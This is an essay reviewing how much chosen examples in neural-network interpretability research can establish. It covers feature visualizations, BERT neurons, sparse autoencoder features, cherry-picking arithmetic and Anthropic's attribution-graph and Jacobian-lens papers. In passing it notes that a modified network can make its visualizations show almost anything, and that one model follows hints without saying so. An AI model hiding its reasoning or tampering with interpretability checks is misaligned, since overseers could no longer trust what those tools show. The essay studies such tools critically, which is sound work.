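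Borowski and colleagues also used the first experiment's data to compare channels hand-picked for interpretability with randomly chosen ones, which bears on whether published pictures are unusually good. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant with either synthetic images (p = .18) or photographs (p = .59). Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor concern, but the data are too limited to support that. A sample of ten people is too small to rule out a moderate difference, and all the hand-picked channels came from one branch of the network, the pooling branch. For two layers, Borowski and colleagues had to pick the channels themselves because the appendix to *Feature Visualization* offered none.

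The test images also came from the extremes of each channel's activation range, to measure the best performance people could reach. A channel that responds to many unrelated things may still respond most strongly to one kind of image, so a randomly chosen channel could look as interpretable as a hand-picked one.

When they answered correctly, participants were more often highly confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Photographs were also the more informative images, so this is mildly reassuring if the worry is that synthetic pictures win unearned belief. But participants were told the right answer after every trial, unlike readers of an article. Some found the synthetic images intuitive and others found them exhausting, and the average rating was neutral.

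### Which part of the photograph matters

A participant can do well on this task while being wrong about the unit. If birds usually sit on branches, someone who mistakes a bird detector for a branch detector will still pick the right photograph. Synthetic images should help most in such cases, because Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recommend them for separating what causes a unit's response from what accompanies the cause.

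Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in 2021, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered one square in each. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. For example, someone who knows that a unit detects birds should choose the copy in which the bird is visible.

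Of five groups of 50 online participants, four each saw a different kind of reference image and one saw none. Participants were right 67 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 60 per cent of the time with no images. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. They scored 66 or 67 per cent, so synthetic images had no detectable advantage over the other kinds. Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63 per cent, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area.

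This is good evidence against a large causal advantage for synthetic images, but the task may not be sensitive enough to detect a small one. Even the blurred photographs, which made it nearly explicit which part mattered, did not help more than the others. Two of the researchers took the test and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points. The squares were all the same size and shape, so they often could not cover exactly the part that activated the unit. Performance also varied greatly between units. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but for another, neither the references nor the test images made clear what it responded to.

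### Whether a network processes visualizations like photographs

If a picture of a cat unit shows what the unit detects in real cats, it should activate much the same parts of the network as real cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this for the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for one known class. For every earlier layer, they measured how closely the pattern of activations from a visualization matched the pattern from photographs of the same class, using a rank correlation r. They then placed the result on a scale:

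s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis compares visualizations with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs of the same class with each other, and r_diff compares photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the network processes a visualization of a cat as it would another photograph of a cat, and 0 means the visualization matches photographs of cats no better than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

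The score stayed near 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level details, but argue that it should match them in the middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

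The measurement undermines any argument that takes the image as a record of how the network recognises a cat, but it supports broader conclusions less well. It covers only last-layer units in one network, and articles are mostly about units in earlier layers. Photographs of one class also tend to share backgrounds and composition, which a synthetic image need not reproduce, so it may be unreasonable to expect a score of 1. The synthetic images did help people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, so a picture can take an unusual path through the network and still inform a reader about the unit. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone able to modify a network can make its visualizations show almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs.

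### Moderate responses

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine image models to test whether larger models have units that are easier to interpret. The largest model has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, and two were trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units, and about 76,000 of the answers passed quality checks.

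None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs looked slightly worse. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent on all the models. They scored lower with synthetic images on every model where Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel could compare the two. One family of models was left out of that comparison because it had no accepted visualization method. The synthetic images may have been less helpful because other researchers had developed the method for making them mainly on GoogLeNet, although Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted its main settings for each model.

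A second part of the study matters more for illustrated articles. The researchers made the task harder for two of the models by drawing the test photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level activates the unit more than 99% of the others do. But in a collection of a million, about 10,000 photographs activate it more strongly, and the reference images all come from the very top of that group. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance.

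The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of the strongest responses. A cluster with its own meaning would have made the harder task unfair. Units that were easy to interpret at the extremes also did not reliably stay easy away from them.

A caption that names what a unit detects normally implies a claim about all the photographs that activate the unit. On this evidence, people learn from a synthetic image mostly about the few photographs that activate the unit most strongly. Real images have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

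### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues describe the same weakness mathematically. They treat a unit as a function f that gives every possible image x an activation f(x) between 0 and 1. An ideal visualization shows the reader which images produce the highest and lowest activations, along with the values f_max and f_min. The reader then uses some rule to predict f(x) for other images.

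There is a trivial rule, which is always to guess the halfway point. It is never wrong by more than half the range:

| f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2 | ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. Two units can share the same highest and lowest points but behave quite differently in between. Suppose both respond most to the same picture of a cat and least to the same grey square, but a photograph of a car activates one strongly and the other hardly at all. Their visualizations are identical, so any rule based on them must make the same prediction for both units and will be badly wrong about at least one.

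A similar result holds for the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to its maximum or its minimum. A guarantee is possible only under strong assumptions about the unit, for example that its activation changes slowly between similar images and that the reader knows how slowly. Even knowing that the function is convex, or that it only rises, is not enough.

These proofs show that visualizations can't be guaranteed to work, not that they usually fail. Each unit has a misleading twin, even among networks trained in the standard way, by minimising errors on a set of examples, but the proofs don't establish how often such twins occur in practice. Borowski and colleagues' participants were in effect answering the closer-to-maximum question, and they got it right far more often than chance. If visualizations do work, it must be because most of the units researchers actually meet are well behaved,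 and only experiments on real inputs can establish that. A row of top dataset examples needs the same support, because it too shows only the upper end of a unit's range.

### One neuron in BERT, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that top examples can be badly misleading in text, because the same neuron can seem to have a clear but different meaning in each dataset. They studied BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and looked for the sentences that most activated particular neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters handling a document, a business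 card and a walkie-talkie.

To see how common this was, the researchers judged 87 sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top examples or random sentences. The sets came from four collections totalling about 625,000 sentences. Two people looked at each set, and both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top examples but only 14 per cent of the random ones. This suggests the patterns were real properties of the sentences, but they did not carry over from one collection to another. The average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

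Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which give each of the 768 numbers an arbitrary weight. Both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets of top examples for these directions. A clear theme among top examples is therefore no sign that a neuron is special. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had noticed that random directions in image networks also often seemed interpretable, though less often than single neurons did.

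The main explanation is how BERT arranges sentences. It gives sentences with similar content similar numbers, so they form clusters. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to come from the same cluster and have something in common. The four collections occupy different regions, so a different cluster is at the edge in each. A few odd sentences also recur. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 per cent of Quora sentences supplied 48 per cent of all top examples, although the illusion persisted without them. Annotators also contributed, since some found nearly three times as many patterns per direction as others.

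BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found them by looking beyond the top examples. They divided each neuron's range into five bands and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one band to the next. It did for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs within any one of the four text collections, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four.

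### Sparse autoencoder features

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are a large part of the reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which should give each meaning a feature of its own. To label a feature, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, researchers take a large collection of texts and keep the K texts with the highest values of

h(x) · w

where h(x) is the model's internal activation on text x and w is the feature's direction. The survey calls this reasonable because a sparse feature should respond only to a certain pattern. Whether a given feature does so is exactly what its top examples cannot show.

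*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two examples from a model that sorts news. One feature activates most strongly on passages about nuclear weapons. It activates less strongly on passages about troops going to Afghanistan and Iraq and about an attack reported by Israeli media, so "international conflict" would be a better label. Another feature seems to detect the Space Shuttle, judging by its strongest activations, but many of the passages that activate it less strongly have nothing to do with spacecraft. The paper describes it as common for features to have a clear focus at their highest activations and a noisier mixture at lower ones.

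A label can also be too broad. If a feature detects what its label describes, new text that fits the label should activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested this with generated passages and found eight features that scored above 0.9 out of 1 on an automated test of interpretability but did not respond to the new passages at all. For three of them, the problem may lie in the generated passages, which began with the words meant to activate the feature. Low automated scores can also mislead, since some other features with low scores responded reliably to new text and looked interpretable to the researchers.

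*DECODE* (2026) describes a problem that might produce unresponsive features of this kind. Two features may divide mathematical terms between them with no discernible principle. A person who sees "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" at the top of one feature's list will label it "mathematics", and will be wrong about all the terms that belong to the other feature.

A typical autoencoder has between about 16,000 and 262,000 features, too many to inspect by hand, so language models now write many of the labels. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted one such procedure to image models. They take the ten images that activate a feature most, and a language model writes a label from captions and activation scores for parts of five of them. A language model then uses the label to predict activations on the other five and on five random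 images. This kind of procedure can miss a feature's moderate responses, because the label is based only on the strongest activations and the test includes moderate ones only if they happen to occur in the ten test images. A label such as "nuclear weapons" could therefore score well even if the feature also responds moderately to other things. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that established measures of interpretability for these features correlated neither with one another nor with this score.

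*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) disputes Anthropic's general claim that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features. It argues that even if many features match human concepts, researchers still need a way to tell which ones do and how those interact with the rest. The examples from 2025 and 2026 make that demand reasonable. They show that a sparse autoencoder feature's top examples can be misleading, but they cover too few features to give much idea of how often this happens.

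### Pictures beside real examples

Feature visualizations are still useful. People predict a unit's strongest responses much better with them than with nothing, and Geirhos and colleagues consider them useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming those hypotheses. They recommend always combining visualizations with other evidence, including dataset examples, and credit Olah and colleagues with the same advice.

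Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show how a single picture can mislead, using unit 143 of layer mixed4a in GoogLeNet. One synthetic image of the unit shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. A diverse set of such images includes some without eyes and one with upward curves, so the unit seems to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly confirm this, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur, which the first image gave no reason to expect.

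But printing the two kinds of image side by side does not automatically help. In the 2021 occlusion study, participants who saw five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than those who saw only one kind. The benefit in the fur example came from using one kind of image to check a guess based on the other, and from being willing to change the label.

Which dataset examples the reader sees also matters. Nine top photographs come from the same extreme as the synthetic image, so they can correct for what the constraints added to that image, but they can't show what activates the unit less strongly. *Feature Visualization* itself points out that a dataset lets researchers examine the whole range of activation. For the news feature, a few passages with weaker activation were enough to show that "nuclear weapons" was the wrong label.

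## What chosen examples can and cannot establish

Even if a unit's label is right and examples from its whole range of activation support it, the reader knows about only one unit in a network that may have thousands. Authors usually show the unit because they think it tells readers something about the rest of the network or about the method that found it. Leavitt and Morcos warned about generalizing from one neuron to the whole network.

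An example can support three claims. The existence claim is that the network contains at least one unit of the kind shown. The frequency claim is that such units are common. The reliability claim is that the method that produced the picture would also work on most other units, prompts or networks a researcher might try.

One genuine example is enough to show that something exists. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is real even if the author searched the whole network to find it. To judge how common or reliable something is, readers also need to know how many cases the author examined and how many resembled the one in the picture, and cherry-picking leaves out these counts. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker et al., 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks, reports that cherry-picking is common in interpretability research.

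### A layer of 500 channels

An invented case shows how much the denominator matters. A layer has 500 channels, and a reader is unsure whether 5 per cent of them (25 channels) or 60 per cent (300 channels) have a clear meaning. An article then shows six clear channels. The standard measure of how far this should move the reader is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | 60% are clear) / P(evidence | 5% are clear)

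The reader multiplies their prior odds by this ratio. If they thought the two hypotheses equally likely and the ratio is 10, they should now think the 60 per cent hypothesis ten times as likely as the other.

If the author went looking for clear channels to show, the ratio is about 1, because even the poorer layer has 25 of them, enough to supply six. The pictures should then leave the reader's belief unchanged. If the author instead drew six channels at random and all six proved clear, the article could print the same six pictures, but the ratio would be (0.60 / 0.05)⁶ = 12⁶, or about 3 million.

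Most authors do something in between, looking at a fair number of channels and printing the good ones. The next table covers the case where an author examined some number of random channels and found at least six clear ones.

| Channels examined | Chance of six or more clear ones if 5% are clear | Chance if 60% are clear | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 64 million | 4.7% | about 3 million |
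| 20 | 0.03% | 99.8% | about 3,000 |
| 50 | 3.8% | nearly 100% | about 26 |
| 100 | 38% | nearly 100% | about 2.6 |
| all 500 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

(Apart from the last row, these figures treat each draw as independent. Drawing without replacement from a real layer of 500 would make the ratios somewhat higher.)

An author who looked at 20 channels still gives the reader very strong evidence if the paper reports that number. Without it, the reader has very little evidence, because they cannot tell which row of the table applies.

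The ratio of 3,000 applies to a reader who knows only that at least six of the 20 channels were clear. If the reader also learns that exactly six were clear, the ratio falls to 12⁶ × (0.40 / 0.95)¹⁴, or about 16, because 14 unclear channels out of 20 would be unlikely if 60 per cent of the layer's channels were clear. The natural estimate is then six out of 20, or 30 per cent, which fits the result better than either hypothesis.

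Chosen examples are weak evidence of frequency. Finding six clear channels means examining about 120 on average if 5 per cent are clear, but only about ten if 60 per cent are. Six good examples from a search known to have taken ten minutes would therefore be some evidence that clear channels are common. But a Distill article often took more than 100 hours, which is enough time to examine 120 channels. The clarity of the examples is also evidence, because the best six of 300 clear channels should look better than the best six of 25, but most readers don't know how good the best channels normally look, so they can't use this evidence.

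### The cover of *Feature Visualization*

The images at the top of *Feature Visualization* are vivid and easy to describe. OpenAI Microscope, a website with visualizations of the units in many image networks, has plenty that are neither. In 2023, critics of this kind of research who work in AI safety compared those images at the top of the paper with a few from a deep layer of Inception-v4, a later network than GoogLeNet, and described the murkier Inception-v4 images as quite typical.

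This warning is fair, but the comparison changes the network as well as the selection. The cover images come from GoogLeNet, so a cleaner test would have used random channels from the same GoogLeNet layers. Borowski and colleagues did compare hand-picked and random GoogLeNet channels, but with too few people to settle the question.

The critics also examined the treatment of channel 55. One thought the supposed car bodies looked more like pool tables, but still called the proposed mixture of cats, foxes and cars a great hypothesis. Their objection was that nobody had shown the description to be complete or useful for predicting the network's behavior.

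The critics conceded that readers need examples to build intuition, that most papers put their most favorable case in the first figure, and that they had done so themselves. They objected to an argument that moves from one chosen example to the next without a systematic test, but they did not claim that feature visualization is useless.

The critics also worried about which methods stay in use. Suppose one method gives a beautiful and accurate picture for 5% of units and nonsense for the rest, while another gives a plain but accurate picture for 60%. If the developers of each method publish their six best pictures, the first method will look better. Researchers who compare methods this way will improve the best case, but the average may not improve at all. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking quality once people aim at it.

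How reliable a method needs to be depends on what it is used for. Someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour needs a method that works on average, or even in the worst case, because the fault may be in a unit where the method fails. A method that works one time in twenty might be enough for someone looking for new phenomena, provided they can tell when it has worked.

One critic searched the titles of papers accepted in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for the word "interpretability". The critic found four and judged that none had tested its technique in a way that an engineer would find compelling. Four is a small sample, and the judgement was the critic's own. But if half of such papers tested their techniques well, a run of four that did not would occur only one time in 16. Because the critic chose the papers by a fixed rule, they are better evidence about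 the field than a dozen hand-picked bad ones would be.

### Circuits and the number of candidates

Selection can weaken even the existence claim, because people see patterns in noise. Bolukbasi and colleagues' two annotators both found a pattern in 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. At that rate, someone who examines 20 meaningless units has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that seems meaningful.

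The problem is worse for circuits, which are groups of units whose connections seem to carry out a computation together. *Zoom In* presents several, including one for curves. Two neighbouring layers with 500 channels each have 250,000 pairs of channels between them. If one pair in 10,000 has a suggestive pattern of weights by chance alone, a researcher who searches every pair can find about 25 suggestive ones that mean nothing.

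Statisticians handle this by demanding stronger evidence as the number of candidates grows. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual significance threshold α by the number of hypotheses m:

α / m = 0.05 / 250,000 = 0.0000002

The 2023 critics complained that *Zoom In* picks its circuits from a huge number of possible ones without making this kind of correction. They are right, but it is hard to see how the paper could have made one. A correction requires a count of the hypotheses and a chance rate for each, and people exploring a network have rarely written down either.

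A more practical remedy is to choose the circuit first and then test it on something that played no part in the choice. Olah and colleagues did this for curve detectors, and the critics accepted that the follow-up work leaves little doubt about how those units operate. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that explanations built from hand-chosen neurons and weights have failed to generalise in other cases. The remaining disagreement is mostly about reliability, since a thorough account of curve detection does not show that the same approach would work on parts of a network that handle something complicated.

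The follow-up test also has to be demanding. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) showed that a network can learn to perform a task solely by having unhelpful parameters deleted. So finding a small part of a network that can perform a task on its own is weak evidence that the full network performs it that way.

A better test is to disable the part and leave everything else running. Wang and colleagues (2022) did this with a circuit that a language model appears to use to finish a sentence with the right person's name. Performance dropped, but by less than it would have if the circuit were the whole explanation. Although Wang and colleagues chose the task, the result is still evidence that the mechanism is real but incomplete.

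### The network, the method and the task

An author could draw channels at random and still mislead readers by drawing them from a favourable network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* openly states that GoogLeNet was chosen for its meaningful neurons, and it comes with code for trying the interfaces on other models. In the invented example, this would be like choosing a layer because 60 per cent of its channels are clear. A random sample from that layer would fairly estimate the share of clear channels in the layer, but not in networks in general. GoogLeNet may not be very unusual, though, since people given real photographs did about equally well on all nine of the image models that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested.

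Researchers also choose techniques by their results. A layer can have tens of thousands of neurons, too many to show, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gathers them into a few groups. It uses non-negative matrix factorization, which describes the activations as a sum of groups and never subtracts one group from another. This suits a network whose activations cannot be negative, but the paper also mentions that the resulting groups seemed more independent and more meaningful. A reader impressed by how meaningful the groups look should remember that this was part of the reason for using the technique.

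Examples can be selected without favouring clarity. Another of their diagrams shows the channels that contributed most to the classification of one photograph, and the calculation of that contribution ignores how easy each channel's picture is to read. If the pictures in that diagram are clear, they are some evidence about the channels that matter for that photograph. They are weaker evidence about other photographs, because the authors chose which one to show.

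In language model research, the chosen example is often a task. The 2023 critics pointed out that the papers they reviewed did not explain how the task was chosen. If a team tries ten tasks and reports only the one with a tidy mechanism, the paper can be correct in every detail and still lead readers to greatly overestimate how often mechanisms are tidy. The critics did not show that anyone had done this. They said that readers could not rule it out, and asked researchers to explain their choices in future.

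The critics also objected that the tasks were too easy, because a person could write a simple program to do them. The researchers therefore had a good idea of what mechanism to look for. People use neural networks mainly for problems that nobody knows how to write a program for. The critics said that such exploratory work should continue, and easy tasks are a reasonable place to start, but success on them provides little evidence about reliability on hard tasks.

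### A quarter of the prompts

Some recent articles do report how often their method worked. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", but warn that the share is difficult to quantify. They describe their published cases as successes, "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere in the model but say they cannot guarantee it.

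Lindsey and colleagues are unusually frank in disclosing that they gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is useful because it shows that a researcher with the same tools should expect to fail more often than not. But it is only a rough guide to reliability, because the team decided for itself which insights were satisfying, and the prompts that interpretability researchers try may be easier or harder to analyse than the ones ordinary users type.

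The one-quarter figure also doesn't establish how common any mechanism is. In one of the article's best-known examples, the model completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", ending the second line with "rabbit". The graph shows features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before the model writes the second line, which suggests that it chose the rhyme in advance. When the researchers suppressed those features or put in others, the probability of the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break.

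Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They offer two explanations for the rest: the model may not always plan, or their tool may miss the features. If p is the share of those poems in which the model plans, d is the share of planned poems in which the tool picks this up, and the tool never raises a false alarm, then

p × d = 0.5

One polished diagram of "rabbit" can't establish whether the model plans in every poem and the tool misses half the cases, or the model plans in only half the poems and the tool detects every case.

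The evidence that the mechanisms exist is much better, because the researchers tested them after picking the examples. Their simplest case is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The graph suggests that the model first works out "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". There would have been no reason to expect that answer if the graph merely looked convincing.

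Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. They also warn that the experiment's design guarantees some of the agreement between graph and intervention, and they put most weight on changes in the model's output. This is good evidence, but it does not fully explain how the model handles the prompt. Alongside the two-step route through Texas, there is a more direct shortcut to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

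Caveats like these are easily lost in a summary, including the paper's own. The introduction says that the model "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps in its head, which is a claim about frequency that a set of existence proofs cannot support by itself. The warning about biased samples comes a little later, so a reader who stops at the summary, or quotes from it, will miss the warning.

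### Rates beside the examples

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) made more use of rates in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another richly illustrated article from Anthropic. Their technique, the Jacobian lens, turns a language model's internal activations into a ranked list of words. They first calculate how a small change in the activation h at layer ℓ would alter the activations at the end of the network, and average the answer over 1,000 passages of text:

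J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

They then apply this average to a particular activation and use the model's own output step, W_U, to convert the result into scores for words:

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The words at the top of the list are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues argue that in the middle layers these words name concepts the model is reasoning with, even when the words never appear in its output.

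The word lists in the article are easy to interpret. The authors say that in their experience legible lists are typical of the middle layers but not universal, that some lists make no sense to them, and that they have not studied this systematically. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists are mostly noise. Readers therefore have the authors' word that the examples are not rare exceptions, but no figure comparable to the quarter.

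For many individual findings, though, they follow the example with a count. In one case, they told a model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The word "bridge" appeared in the lists anyway, and so did "damn", as if the model had noticed its failure. A figure like that makes cherry-picking easy because there are many words and layers to choose from, and the caption says that the authors chose the layer separately for each panel.

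They then repeated the experiment with 40 concepts and checked whether "damn", or any word beginning with "fail", appeared near the top of the list at any point in the sentence.

| Share of trials in which the word appeared | Finished model, told not to think of X | Model before assistant training, told not to think of X | Either model, told to think of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% | 0% |
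| "Damn" | 82% | 30% | 0% |

"Damn" could turn up by accident when looking at every word and many layers, but it had just as many chances when the instruction was to think about the concept, and it never did. This comparison addresses the selection problem far better than more examples would. It still leaves the interpretation open, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the words might be a reaction to the instruction, unrelated to any failure to follow it.

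Some examples in the article have less evidence behind them. A set of prompts about bereavement, meant to show sympathy appearing before the model replies, has nine items. The comparison with two older techniques, the logit lens and the tuned lens, uses six prompts chosen to illustrate how those techniques fail. On two of the six, the logit lens produces little but noise.

They also ran a larger test on six families of prompts whose intermediate concepts they knew in advance. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens in all six, but only modestly in two. The chosen prompts illustrate the difference between the techniques well, but they make it look bigger than it usually is. The test also slightly favours the lens, because it uses only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single unit of text, which are the only concepts the basic lens can name.

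*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, is favourable overall. The reviewer writes that some of the more abstract chosen examples, such as the lens revealing that a model had recognised a fluorescent protein from its sequence, made it "feel pretty obvious that something interesting is going on". The reviewer was persuaded even more by experiments in which changing an intermediate concept changed the answer accordingly, but still expects the lens to miss some concepts and to report others that are not there.

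A commenter on the review describes testing that expectation, using criteria set in advance, on a smaller open model known to follow hints without saying so. The lens found little in control cases where there was nothing to find, which is better than the reviewer had predicted. But it scored 0.746 at detecting the behaviour, against 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies, a lead too small to meet the commenter's standard. A forum comment is weak evidence, but this one addresses reliability directly, which the fluorescent protein example cannot do.

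The reviewer's attempt to reproduce one result shows how much the evidence can depend on the prompt. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". Or it might combine a general representation of Frenchness with the information that the answer is a capital, without any intermediate step. Under the second account, swapping out "France" or "Paris" should have similar effects in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept worked significantly better there, which favours the two-step account. On a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the reviewer found some prompts where the two swaps worked about equally well. An author could therefore have illustrated either account with a real example from that model.

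## Whether a striking pattern can count as evidence by itself

One example can show that something exists only if it is more than a coincidence, and anyone who searches a large network will find coincidences. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay by Olah and Jermyn that Anthropic published in March 2024, argues that some patterns are too striking for this worry to apply. The essay is probably the fullest defence of research led by pictures. Olah also co-wrote *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In*.

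Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is such a young science that its researchers don't yet know what the hypotheses are. Researchers in an established field usually know which hypotheses are worth testing, so they can design a measurement that distinguishes between them. Olah and Jermyn compare interpretability researchers to a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain how the Sun produces energy, who would have missed nuclear physics. A single number is little help in that position, but a detailed picture might suggest an explanation that nobody had considered. On this view, custom interactive graphics are research equipment, like the glassware that early chemists often made for themselves.

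That is a good reason to make pictures, but it doesn't establish that what they show is real.

### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn's test for whether a qualitative result is real is what they call the signal of structure. This is any structure in the observations "which cannot be an artifact of measurement or have come from another source", and so must reflect the thing under study. They describe it as an informal relative of statistical significance. A significance test compares one hypothesis, ideally chosen in advance, with chance. The signal of structure is a pattern nobody predicted that is so complex that chance is out of the question. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

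1. The observations contain a pattern too detailed to be noise.
2. Neither the instrument nor anything else involved in the observation could have supplied it.
3. So it reflects some structure in the object, even if nobody understands that structure yet.

Their first case is the drawing of cells in *Micrographia*, Robert Hooke's 1665 book of observations through a microscope. A faulty lens can distort an image or add a flare, but it can't add rows of tiny walled compartments. The second is DeepDream, a Google technique from 2015 that adjusts a picture to strengthen whatever a network already responds to in it, until eyes and animal faces appear in photographs of clouds. The third is the set of weights between curve detectors in GoogLeNet. (A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another.)

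Olah and Jermyn also give a numerical example, so the argument doesn't depend on beauty or even on images. When researchers plot the performance of neural networks against their size on logarithmic axes, the results fall along remarkably clean lines.

### Cherry-picking and chance

Olah and Jermyn say that Hooke's cells would be just as real if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and never reported them. Some arithmetic shows when this is right. Suppose chance would produce an equally striking pattern in a share q of cases, and a researcher looks at N cases. The probability of finding at least one is

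1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≤ Nq

If q, the probability that a given pair of channels shows such a pattern by chance, is 1 in 10,000, a researcher who searches 250,000 pairs will almost certainly find one. But if q is one in a trillion, the probability of finding one by chance is at most 1 in 4 million, so it no longer matters how many dull pairs the researcher left out.

The hard part is estimating q, because it has to cover every pattern that would have impressed the researcher, including all the ones that didn't turn up. Imagine that the weights between two channels form a five-by-five grid and that each weight is positive or negative at random. Any particular arrangement of signs has a probability of 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million, which sounds safe. But if a thousand different arrangements would have looked meaningful, the search should find several by luck:

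250,000 × 1,000 / 2²⁵ ≈ 7.5

Neighbouring weights in a real network probably also resemble each other more than random signs do, which would make neat shapes more common still.

One curve-shaped grid would therefore be weak evidence, but the curve detectors are much more convincing because the pattern repeats across a family of units. Olah and colleagues describe early curve detectors that excite later ones of the same orientation through positive weights, which are themselves arranged in a curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later ones. After seeing one grid, a researcher can roughly predict the grid for another orientation. In the simplified example, each exact match would have only a 1 in 34 million chance of occurring by luck. Hooke's drawing and the DeepDream images contain far more detail than 25 signs, so the first premise seems safe for all three cases.

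### The canals of Mars

A pattern can be too orderly to be noise and still be an illusion. In 1877, the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported a network of fine lines on Mars. The American astronomer Percival Lowell later mapped hundreds of them and took them for irrigation canals. Other observers drew them too. Straight lines across a planet don't arise by chance, so the canals easily satisfy the first premise.

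The Martian canals fail the second test, because the lines came from the observers themselves. In 1903, the astronomer Edward Maunder and the schoolteacher J. E. Evans had schoolboys copy pictures of Mars from various distances. Many of the boys drew canals even when the picture had none, apparently because the eye joins small irregular marks it can't quite make out. Photographs from the Mariner 4 probe in 1965 showed craters and no canals.

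Defenders of the signal of structure could reply that the canals were always at the limit of what a telescope could show, whereas Olah and Jermyn have in mind patterns that are glaringly obvious once someone has seen them. This is a fair reply, and a reason to be more suspicious of faint patterns than of bold ones. But the signal of structure is defined as structure that *cannot* have come from anywhere else, so a pattern that turns out to be an illusion never had it. A researcher can still wrongly judge that a pattern meets this definition, as Lowell presumably did when he thought his canals could not have come from anywhere but Mars.

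The essay's historical examples have a selection problem of their own. Cells, stellar spectra and superconductivity all turned out to be real, which is largely why people remember them. They show that a striking observation can be a great discovery, but estimating how often that happens would also require counting the striking observations that came to nothing.

### Saliency maps

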